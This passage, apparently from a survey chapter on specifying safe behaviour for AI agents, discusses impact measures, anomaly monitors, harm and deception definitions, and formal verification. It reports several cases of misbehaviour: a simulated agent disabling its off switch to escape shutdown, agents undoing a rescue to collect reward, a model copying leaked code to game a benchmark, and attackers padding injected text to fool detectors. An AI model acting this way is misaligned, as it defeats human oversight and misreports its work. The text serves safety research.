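The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to the task. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. They argue this works because a broken vase hinders every goal that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve the things people care about.

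Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can produce strange behaviour. Suppose the company's server empties its trash folder every midnight. Tonight the folder holds Ms Berg's contract, which a clerk threw away by mistake, and the record of a former customer who has asked the company to erase it. The clerk tells the agent to rescue the contract. There are three obvious baselines:

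- **Starting state:** how things were when the agent began. Both files existed.
- **Inaction:** how things would be if the agent had never acted. By morning, neither file would exist.
- **Stepwise inaction:** how things would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

By morning there are four possible situations: both files exist, only the contract does, only the record does, or neither does. The agent can delete a file but cannot bring one back, so it can reach all four situations from "both", two from "only the contract", and one from "neither". The table shows the share of the four situations whose reachability differs from the baseline, counting gains as well as losses. For stepwise inaction, the table gives the sum of the penalties for the separate actions, each judged by its effect on the next morning.

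| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues only the contract | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rescues both files | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rescues the contract, then puts it back in the trash | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The clerk wants the run in the top row. With the starting state as baseline, the agent does better by rescuing both files, which blocks an erasure the customer asked for. With inaction as baseline, it does better by collecting its reward for the rescue and then putting the contract back. Only stepwise inaction makes the wanted run the cheapest. (Relative reachability ignores gains, so without a discount it would charge nothing for the rescue under the inaction baseline, and the agent would have no reason to undo it.)

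Krakovna and colleagues found the same two faults in simulations with a conveyor belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents took a plate of sushi off the belt before a hungry person could eat it. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent rescued a vase from falling off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on. No version with the stepwise inaction baseline did either.

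Stepwise inaction works only if the comparison includes later effects. An agent that drops a file into the trash at 17:00 has done nothing irreversible by 17:01. Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be, using an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. When the penalty compared outcomes several steps ahead and applied to gains as well as losses, the agent left the switch alone. When only losses were penalised, the agent disabled the switch, since escaping shutdown takes no options away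 from it.

Even with look-ahead, the agent is not penalised for damage that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Likewise, an agent that wiped Ms Berg's contract at 23:59 would not be penalised. A better default might be to hand over to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a related proposal by Kosoy, which uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as a reference for judging performance, not side effects.

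Impact measures also miss harm that does not change the state description. If the agent mails Ms Berg's record to the other Berg, every file is still in place, and the measure registers a change only if the state includes what each person knows. Conversely, a harmless job such as merging two customer databases at a clerk's request gets a very high impact score, because it permanently changes thousands of records.

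The exact calculation is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds, because it requires a world model and knowledge of whether each state can be reached from every other. Designers of language-model agents use rougher substitutes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, though *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models.

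The most relevant test for an office agent does not use a do-nothing baseline, since nearly every office task requires some change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines which changes each request authorises. Any other change the agent makes, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as collateral damage. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2% of the runs caused collateral damage. In a typical case, an agent answers a customer's email about an outage and also comments on the internal ticket without being asked.

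The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the others. One ambiguous task is to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two, and any change made before asking for clarification counted as a violation. The headline figure, that 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also caused damage, is inflated because the benchmark counts the goal as met in every ambiguous task. Without those tasks, it is 4.1%.

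The benchmark also ignores everything the agent reads. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that reading can be an irreversible side effect. For example, if the agent opens a supplier's sealed bid before the deadline, the company may have to cancel the tender, even though the agent changed nothing.

### Improbability under a reference model

Statistical methods use past behaviour as the reference. The designer fits a model P₀ to runs that seem normal, so that it gives a probability for each next action. The rule then sets a threshold ε:

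□ P₀( next action | run so far ) ≥ ε

This is a safety property, because an improbable action completes a bad prefix. A threshold on the probability of a whole run would need to be adjusted for length, because twenty actions that each have a probability of one half have a joint probability of about one in a million, although none of them is improbable. The actions also have to be defined coarsely, for example as "mail the customer", because almost every email has unique wording.

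The threshold ε determines the number of false alarms. If 1 ordinary action in 2,000 falls below ε and a run has 20 actions, about 1% of harmless runs raise an alarm, which is far too many when bad runs are rare.

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and that the detector raises an alarm in 99% of bad runs and 1% of harmless ones. A million runs include 100 bad ones, which produce 99 alarms, and 999,900 harmless ones, which produce 9,999. Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1%. In general, with π for the share of bad runs, t for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

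share of alarms that are real = πt / ( πt + (1 − π)f )

Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly changes the result. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Axelsson (1999) made this point about attacks on computer networks, where the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

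With 10,000 requests a week, the company would get about 100 false alarms for each real one. A clerk could review 100 runs a week, so the detector might still be useful for choosing which runs to check, but it would be much less suitable for blocking payments. Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged runs would raise the share of real alarms to about half, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent.

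Published tests tend to hide this problem because they contain too many bad runs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One detector they built ranked a random attacked run above a random harmless run 88% of the time, but it would raise 12 false alarms for every real one if 2% of runs were attacks. At that rate, 11.7% of alarms were real when the test included only ordinary harmless runs, and 3.9% were real when it included only harmless runs designed to be difficult.

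*StepShield* (2026) reports a better figure for a language-model judge, which caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alarms were real. But 8.1% of the runs in that test were rogue, a rate *StepShield* calls realistic. If 1 in 10,000 runs were rogue, the same judge would raise almost 600 false alarms for each real one.

Such a detector classifies harmful behaviour as normal if the behaviour is common. Once the golf cart has driven the same route for a month, its most probable next action is to drive that route again. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this effect in security logs, where a detector that keeps updating its baseline can start to treat a persistent anomaly as normal. At the company, a forwarding rule that someone forgot to switch off would soon become part of the reference.

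An attacker can also make a bad run look ordinary. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can control. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the detector in the example above caught only 3% of attacks, down from 77%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on an agent.

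Many unusual runs are harmless, such as the agent's next hundred runs after the company changes couriers. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested departures from a learned model of coding agents' runs as a warning sign. Counting the steps that the model rejected was slightly better than guessing on one collection of runs and worse on another. Combining this count with other signs, such as an unusual final state, gave moderately better results.

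*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares each group of runs with other groups, rather than with past runs. It summarises each action, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights regions where one group has many more actions than the others. A person then reads a few examples and decides whether anything is wrong. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from software projects, the map showed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the projects' edit histories unusually often. The histories still contained the removed code, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers deleted the histories, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

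Looking at a project's history is ordinary for a programmer. When Zhong and colleagues showed a similar action from another benchmark to a language-model judge, it rated the action as routine until they told it about the loophole. Comparing groups revealed misbehaviour that no single action could. However, the comparison works poorly when every group misbehaves equally often, and it may miss misbehaviour that occurs in only one or two runs.

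*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) observes that some behaviour is odd only in view of the task. Whether a €400 refund is routine or bizarre, for example, depends on the complaint. Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck therefore gives a language model the user's request and has it judge whether the agent's latest action pursues some other goal. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck still worked on a benchmark where detectors trained on different data did no better than chance. If 2% of runs were attacks, between 10% and 32% of its alarms would be correct, depending on the language model it used.

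### Conditions outside the design

A designer can also define which situations are expected and say nothing about behaviour. Let D be the set of conditions that the designers planned and tested for. For a self-driving car, D might cover certain roads, speeds and weather. For the office agent, it might cover letters in English or German, refunds up to €1,000 and the four tools in their current versions. The rule is that the agent hands over to a clerk as soon as conditions leave D:

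□ ( ¬D → X handover )

Nobody has to list the unforeseen conditions, because everything outside D counts as one. But the definition covers only the variables that D specifies. Harel and colleagues ask whether a valet-parking robot would notice a pet asleep under a car. If D specifies only the light, the slope and the size of the car, a garage where all three are within range is inside D even with a pet under the car, so the pet does not count as an unforeseen condition.

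Combinations of conditions are another problem. Twenty true-or-false conditions give more than a million combinations, and the designers may have tested a few thousand. If D only sets limits for each condition separately, nobody has tried most of the situations inside it. Harel and colleagues also expect new kinds of objects and events to appear after the design is finished.

For an agent that works through tools, a simple measurement is the share of its tool calls that go to tools its designers tested. Abbasi and colleagues used a similar share to study their detectors, hiding the names of more and more tools. Their best detector based on sequences of calls raised false alarms in 4.5% of harmless runs when every tool was familiar and in 73.7% when none were. Training the detector with some tool names hidden largely prevented this increase. A detector of unexpected behaviour therefore also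 has design conditions, and a software update can put it outside them even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

Agents can also do much worse when only their surroundings change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on the same tasks with and without added hazards. The instruction and the correct final result stayed the same, but the pass rate fell by 38.2 percentage points when hazards were added. It fell most when the hazard was an instruction from somebody other than the person who had set the task. This supports varying the surroundings as well as the tasks in tests, although failing a task is not necessarily harmful.

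A letter in Finnish about a late parcel is strange by this definition but harmless. The agent could probably have answered it, and the handover takes a clerk a few minutes. The definition can also miss harm that occurs in ordinary conditions, which is more serious. Ms Berg's record can go to the other Berg on an ordinary day, and the golf cart wears out the grass in the conditions it was built for.

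In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reworded the instructions for everyday computer tasks, looking for versions that led an agent to do something unsafe. They kept the instructions realistic and free of harmful requests. In one case, an agent that was supposed to set up a single restricted account changed the login settings for the whole system. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search succeeded from up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks. Because the search was designed to find harm, this figure does not show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

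Jones and colleagues needed another reference point for unexpected behaviour because neither the requests nor the surroundings were unusual. They count behaviour as unintended if it is unsafe and departs from what the user meant. This definition is the closest to the everyday meaning of "unexpected" but the hardest to formalise. They consider it infeasible to include every relevant constraint in an instruction, so people or language models have to judge each run.

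## Defining harm, deception and malicious intent

Jones and colleagues count behaviour as unintended only if it is also unsafe, so their definition depends on what "unsafe" means. A company can tell its clerks not to harm or deceive customers, and the clerks will mostly know what it means. But to use words like "unsafe", "harm" and "deceive" in a formula, somebody has to define a predicate for each one and decide exactly when it is true.

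### Forbidding an outcome, an intention or a capability

Suppose the company owes Ms Berg a refund and wants to be sure that its agent doesn't talk her out of it. It could forbid any of the following:

- **An outcome:** a customer goes without a refund because of something the agent wrote.
- **An intention:** the agent writes something in order to make a customer give up a refund.
- **A capability:** the agent is able to write freely to customers who are due a refund. (They get a standard letter instead.)

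To check the outcome, the company has to know what happened after the mail went out and whether Ms Berg would have claimed her money if the mail had been different. No log records what she would have done. However, the rule covers careless mistakes as well as schemes, and Ms Berg loses money either way.

To check the intention, the company needs evidence of why the agent wrote what it did, which a single email rarely provides. A tester can remove the suspected motive, for example by telling the agent that refunds no longer count against it, and see whether the email changes. This test is unreliable with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A test scenario that gives the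 agent a motive to cheat may therefore produce cheating that would never happen in real use.

A capability is easiest to check when it depends on tools and permissions, because a designer can prove what those allow. If it lies in the model itself, testers who fail to elicit it may only have used poor prompts. Capability rules also tend to reduce an agent's usefulness the most. In this example, the agent can no longer write Ms Berg a helpful explanation.

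Switching from one kind of rule to another usually replaces one missing piece of evidence with a different one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Checking this rule takes a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

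### Harm

The best-known account of harm in philosophy says that an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. This account has so many counterexamples that the philosopher Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed dropping the notion. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to rescue the notion with causal models in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine the value of each variable from the others. To find out what would have happened if X had been different, one replaces the equation for X with a fixed value and recalculates. Beckers and colleagues add an outcome variable, a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could expect. An event X = x with outcome o harms a person if both of these hold:

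- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** There is an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" means that changing X to x′ would have led to o′, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.

H1 deals with withheld benefits. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman has harmed him on the simple account. Under H1 this is not harm, because nothing entitles Robin to expect them and his utility is no lower than the default. Likewise, the office agent harms Ms Berg if it doesn't send a €20 refund that the company owes her, but not if it doesn't send a €20 goodwill voucher.

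The voucher and the refund have the same causal structure and the same amounts. They differ only in d, which the definition does not determine. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree. A waiter who gets no tip has been harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but arguably not in a European country where nobody expects one. Leaving d open also creates a lot of work for a designer, because someone has to decide what every customer, supplier and clerk is entitled to.

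H2 deals with harm that would have happened anyway. Impact measures failed on the agent that wiped Ms Berg's contract at 23:59, a minute before the server would have emptied the trash. Let A = 1 if the agent wipes the file, M = 1 if the midnight job deletes it, and L = 1 if it is lost. The equations are:

M = ¬A

L = A ∨ M

The actual values are A = 1, M = 0 and L = 1. If we set A to 0 and recalculate, M becomes 1 and the contract is still lost, so on the simple account the agent did no harm. Under H2, we can hold M at its actual value of 0, since the midnight job did not delete the contract. With A = 0 and M = 0, the contract survives. So the agent caused the loss, and it harmed Ms Berg because she could expect the company to keep her contract. If the agent also wipes the record of the former customer who asked for erasure, the same calculation shows that it caused the deletion, but it did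 no harm because that customer wanted the deletion.

In an appendix, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simplified version of the definition that omits the step of holding M fixed, though it notes that actual causation is more complicated. A designer who used the simplified version would conclude that the 23:59 deletion caused no harm.

Holding variables fixed can also count too much as harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit in eight seconds. Bob, the driver of the self-driving car, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he is hurt by the fence and 0 if he is hurt by the collision. If we hold fixed that no collision took place, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered away. Steering into the fence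 therefore counts as harming Bob, even though it saved him from something worse.

The definition of strict harm handles such cases by also requiring that the actual outcome be no better than what the alternative would have led to with nothing held fixed. Without steering, Bob's utility would have been 0, which is worse than the 0.5 he actually got, so he suffered harm but not strict harm. Wiping the contract is a strict harm because the alternative would have led to an equally bad outcome.

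Bob claims he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the list of alternatives makes hitting the fence a strict harm. A manufacturer could therefore avoid this verdict by leaving that option out of the model. The office agent's alternatives should always include asking a clerk.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that the definition is too permissive, because causing a bad outcome is necessary but not sufficient for harm, and because the freedom to choose which variables to hold fixed makes harmless actions count as harmful. By their analysis, most of the disagreement disappears if one considers only strict harm. The remaining difference is that Richens and colleagues compare the agent's action with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues reply with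 the example of a doctor who prescribes a suitable drug to a patient who then has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor took the default action, so Richens and colleagues would find no harm, yet the drug left the patient worse off. A default action seems better suited to judging whether an agent did its job properly, and a default utility to judging whether a customer has reason to complain.

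All of this establishes only whether harm occurred. A designer who wants to limit expected harm also needs probabilities and degrees of harm, which Beckers and colleagues add in *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

### Deception

Francis Rhys Ward and others published a formal definition of deception in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and test it in two small games. It builds on the philosophical idea that to deceive is intentionally to cause a false belief that one doesn't hold true oneself. An agent S deceives T about a proposition φ if:

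1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The definitions of belief and intention used here depend only on behaviour, so they can be applied without inspecting the agent's internals. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, meaning that it would have been willing to choose differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

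In the first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its type and either defends or retreats. T sees only this move and wants to attack S only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if it is not attacked, plus 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is retreating for a weak S. T's best strategy is to attack whenever S retreats. A weak S therefore defends, because defending earns it 2 points and retreating only 1. T then believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it could see that S was strong, and would have attacked if it could see that S was weak. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat for 3 points, so it defends to prevent the attack. S defends whatever its type, so by the definition it does not itself believe that it is strong, and all three conditions are met.

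An honest mistake does not meet the third condition. Suppose the courier's website wrongly lists Ms Berg's parcel as delivered, and the agent tells her it was delivered and closes the complaint. The agent would have filed a claim if the website had listed the parcel as lost, so it believes what it wrote and has not deceived her. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same distinction for a language model that repeats a common misconception. The model may do so only because the false sentence is a likely continuation of the text, not because the sentence is misleading.

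A careless agent is harder to classify. Suppose it writes "your parcel has been delivered" to every customer who complains, without checking. It would send this message whatever it observed about the parcel, so it does not believe the message, and whether it deceives them depends on the first condition. It does if it sends the message because customers then stop writing, but not if the cause is a broken template.

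The definition also covers misleading truths. Suppose the agent truthfully writes to Ms Berg, "We posted your replacement on Monday", but doesn't mention that the parcel came back on Tuesday with a torn label and that it has already returned the parcel to stock. Ms Berg thinks the replacement is on its way and waits, though she would have asked for a refund if she had known. If the agent left out Tuesday's events so that she would wait, it deceived her about the proposition "the replacement is on its way", and a filter for false statements would not have caught it. Silence can count too, as long as it is one of the agent's options in the model. Philosophers disagree about this, according to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), and some hold that one can deceive people just by letting them keep a false belief.

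The second condition still fails if the agent thinks that the parcel is lost, writes that it is on its way, and happens to be right, because Ms Berg's belief is then true. A company would want to catch this agent before it tells a customer something false. The definition in *AI Deception* (2025) would catch it, because it requires only that the induced belief differ from the sender's own. That definition also leaves out intention and considers the effect on the receiver's actions, but the designer still has to establish what the agent believes.

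Other researchers disagree about whether to define deception in terms of belief and intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows from research on animal behaviour and avoids both terms, because it is unclear whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. Its working definition is a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Under this definition, an honest error that happens to save a company a refund is hard to distinguish from a lie. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps both terms, measures deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour separately, and counts only the combination as deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* accepts that a broad behavioural definition can be useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse to explain why a model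 behaved as it did. Engineers need that explanation to repair the model, though a monitor can block mail without it.

Sahbane and colleagues also compared two ways of preventing deception. The first removes a capability, S's influence over T, during training. With this method, S learned to be honest in the game with the attacks. In the second game, T has to guess a number that only S can see. S usually gains when T guesses correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. Under the first method, S learned nothing in this game because influencing T was its only way to score. The second method targets deception itself by letting S adopt a new strategy only if the strategy is not deceptive under the definition. With this method, S learned to report the number honestly every time.

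The check makes no mistakes in these games because it tries every possible situation. T's strategy and the proposition to check must be specified in advance, and training has to start from a strategy already known to be safe. For the office agent, T is Ms Berg, and nobody can list what she would do after every mail the agent might have written.

### Malicious software

Kramer and Bradfield (2010), in *A General Definition of Malware*, leave intention out altogether. They argue that malicious intent is generally not observable and that users care only about the effect. Harmful effects are observable, so they define malware by the damage it does to correct software. A program s damages a program s′ if s′ is correct on its own but incorrect once s has acted on it:

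correct(s′) and not correct(s(s′))

Damage can also be indirect, through other programs. This is not yet a definition of malware, because antivirus software damages viruses. Kramer and Bradfield therefore call a program malware if it damages at least one system that itself damages nothing but malware. In their notation:

mal(s) if and only if s ⊨ νM( ∃D( ∀D(M) ) )

Here ∃D(φ) means "damages some system that satisfies φ", and ∀D(φ) means "damages only systems that satisfy φ". The definition refers to itself, and ν resolves this by starting with every system classed as malware and then removing those that are clearly safe. Take an invoice program, a worm that corrupts it and an antivirus tool that disables the worm. The invoice program is not malware because it damages nothing. The worm is malware because it damages the invoice program, which damages nothing and so trivially damages only malware.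 The antivirus tool is not malware because it damages only the worm, which damages a harmless program. Two programs that damage only each other both count as malware, because neither is ever removed from the initial set.

Because this definition does not depend on intent, a faulty update that breaks the invoice program is also malware. This is an odd use of the word, but it is acceptable in a rule because the company wants to keep out the faulty update too.

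Kramer and Bradfield's definition depends mostly on the predicate "correct", which they leave others to define. Their example is a program that sorts a list of numbers, with the condition that each number in the result is at most as large as the next. They ask whether this condition is strong enough. It isn't, because an intruder could replace every number with zero and the list would still be sorted. The condition must also require the result to contain the original numbers. Whenever a specification of correctness has such a gap, the definition fails to count some damage as damage. Correctness may also depend on who authorised an action. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* notes that what counts as malware depends on context and not on functionality alone. For example, a rule that forwards all of a clerk's mail to another address is a convenience if the clerk sets it up before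 a holiday, but spyware if a stranger does. *On malfunction, mechanisms and malware classification* (Primiero, Solheim and Spring, 2019) describes malware by how it transforms the state of the host system, but a designer who uses this description as a rule still has to specify which states are bad.

Defining malware as something that damages a correct system works poorly when the system is a language model, because there is no agreed specification of a model's correct behaviour. A company deploying an agent can substitute its own rules and call the agent correct if it obeys them. Text hidden in a web page then counts as malware if it gets the agent to mail out a record, but text that gets the agent to praise a particular courier counts only if a rule forbids that. A model that already has a planted trigger when the company receives it was never correct, so by this definition nobody damaged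 it.

Kramer and Bradfield's definition works better when the model causes the damage. People agree on what a correct customer database or payment ledger looks like, and an agent that corrupts one damages it in the definition's sense. A designer can therefore use the definition to protect ordinary software from the agent before anyone can say what a correct agent would be.

### Eight levels of specification

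Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications in eight levels by how much safety each would provide if successfully implemented. The examples apply the levels to the office agent.

| Level | Specification | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent runs without rules |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuition | Clerks read a sample of mails and mark the bad ones |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | "Treat customer information with appropriate care", with a language model as judge |
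| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The log rule, the approval rule and the daily limit |
| 4 | Logic in which learned components define some human concepts | No mail with customer data to outsiders, where a classifier recognises customer data |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI composes from parts, all of which people audit | A formal version of the whole staff handbook |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | "The agent harms no customer", with utilities and defaults for everyone |
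| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in all contexts | None |

Most of the agent's rules are at level 3. The leak bound is at level 4, because a program has to recognise a leak in free text. A designer can sometimes replace a level 4 rule with a cruder one at level 3, such as the limit on whom the agent may mail once it has opened a record. The cruder rule may well be safer in practice, because the levels are ranked as if success were certain, and it is much more likely at level 3.

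### Why outcomes need a world model

A rule about outcomes needs a world model because the trace ends before the outcome. Suppose the agent emails Ms Berg that she can claim until 30 June, but the deadline is 15 June. The trace contains the email, but whether it harms her depends on when she reads it, whether she checks the date and whether the company accepts late claims.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the agent then observes. A specification assigns each combination of agent and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no customer is harmed. A verifier computes or bounds this number.

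The model returns a set of distributions rather than one, so that it can represent ignorance. A customer with the wrong date might miss the deadline with a probability anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the company may have no basis for choosing a figure in that range. The verifier must then show that the rule holds for every figure in the range. If the rule allows a risk of at most 20%, the mail fails the check. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that a model of people could be both accurate and understandable.

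They also rank world models, from level 0, where all assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the designer needs no model because the rule holds in every possible world. Levels 1 to 4 run from a black-box simulator to models that have been proved consistent with the laws of physics. The approval rule can reach level 5. If every payment passes through verified code that checks for approval, the rule holds whatever happens with customers, suppliers or the weather. Rules that cover more tend to rely on weaker models. "The agent harms no customer" would be at level 6 as a specification, but for the foreseeable future it would have to rely on a model from the bottom of the world-model scale.

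Errors in the model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is 98% after 20 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

### Letting a classifier define a term

At level 4, a neural network supplies the meaning of a word, which gives the designer predicates that nobody could write by hand. A classifier trained on enough examples may recognise customer data in "our client in Leeds is late again", which no list of strings would catch. The formula then has a definite truth value for every mail, so a monitor can enforce it.

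However, any proof then applies to the classifier rather than to the concept it stands in for. Suppose an agent drafts 500 mails to outsiders each week that contain customer data, and the classifier flags 98% of them. A verifier can prove that the agent never sends a flagged mail. The proof is sound, but the ten mails that the classifier misses still go out every week. More may get through when an agent optimises against the classifier (Goodhart's law) or when an attacker looks for wording that it misclassifies.

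The position of a predicate in a rule determines which classification errors are dangerous. In "if a mail contains customer data, it may go only to that customer or the company", a missed case causes a leak, while a false alarm only blocks a harmless mail. In "the agent closes an account only if the customer's mail contains consent", a false alarm lets the agent close an account without consent. The first classifier should return yes when uncertain and the second should return no, so a designer can't safely use the same cut-off for both.

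A classifier also hides decisions about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about whether certain cases count. A written definition makes the disagreement visible, for instance as a dispute about the default utility, whereas nobody knows why a network draws the line where it does. One precaution Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is to use several specifications at once, so that an email would have to pass all of them.

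Learning the entire specification from human decisions is even riskier. In reward learning, a program infers what people value from their behaviour, but most kinds of data fit more than one answer, even in unlimited quantity. If every customer who received a refund in a company's records had a valid complaint and was also angry, it would be impossible to tell from any number of such records whether the clerks gave refunds because the complaints were valid or because the customers were angry.

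### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that specifications about real-world outcomes will not yield strong guarantees in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical and social world. He cites the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults but had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

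His main example is a machine that synthesises DNA and comes with a proof that it can do no harm. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The harm from a chatbot's misinformation may be even harder to predict, because nobody can say in advance whose mind to model, or whether that person will delete the answer or read it out in a political speech.

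Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be correct without being exact. If it specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and that is true, a proof can rely on it. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. Ammann argues that one can show a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and ruling out that any pair lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It takes far less work than simulating a body, but it covers only infection, not every way a DNA sequence can do harm.

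Steve Omohundro, like Ammann a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a specification that leaves out the biology. In a comment on Ammann's post, he suggests that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that the machine provably refuse all others. More generally, he wants a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the world that lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof that the action meets its specification. The proof then covers what the machine can do rather than what results from it, and the board's judgement about what is harmful remains outside the proof.

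*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes two safeguards for DNA synthesis. The first is synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The second is an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. A commenter on Dickson's post called the DNA example a straw man because the proposal was only to block certain pathogens, but Dickson's objection applies in full to the second safeguard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that the biology needed for such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress.

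Ammann also relies on monitoring. If observations depart from the world model, the system switches to a more cautious backup. Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need a monitor. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that advocates tend to cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced general AI when they argue that it is important.

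For narrow systems, the replies mostly succeed. The office agent's payment rules, for example, need no model of customers. Power grids and supply chains fall between the extremes, because engineers work with tested models and can bound what they don't know. Dickson is right that a proof about a model still leaves the question of whether the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication, which requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

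The two sides disagree less about general systems than their tone suggests. Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Overapproximation causes the difficulty, because a sound model of Ms Berg has to include every reaction she might have to a mail. If the model includes the possibility that she does something disastrous after reading any mail, no mail counts as safe. If it leaves that out, it may no longer be sound. Large numbers make it easier to forecast, for example, how many of 10,000 customers will telephone after a price rise, but not what one customer will do.

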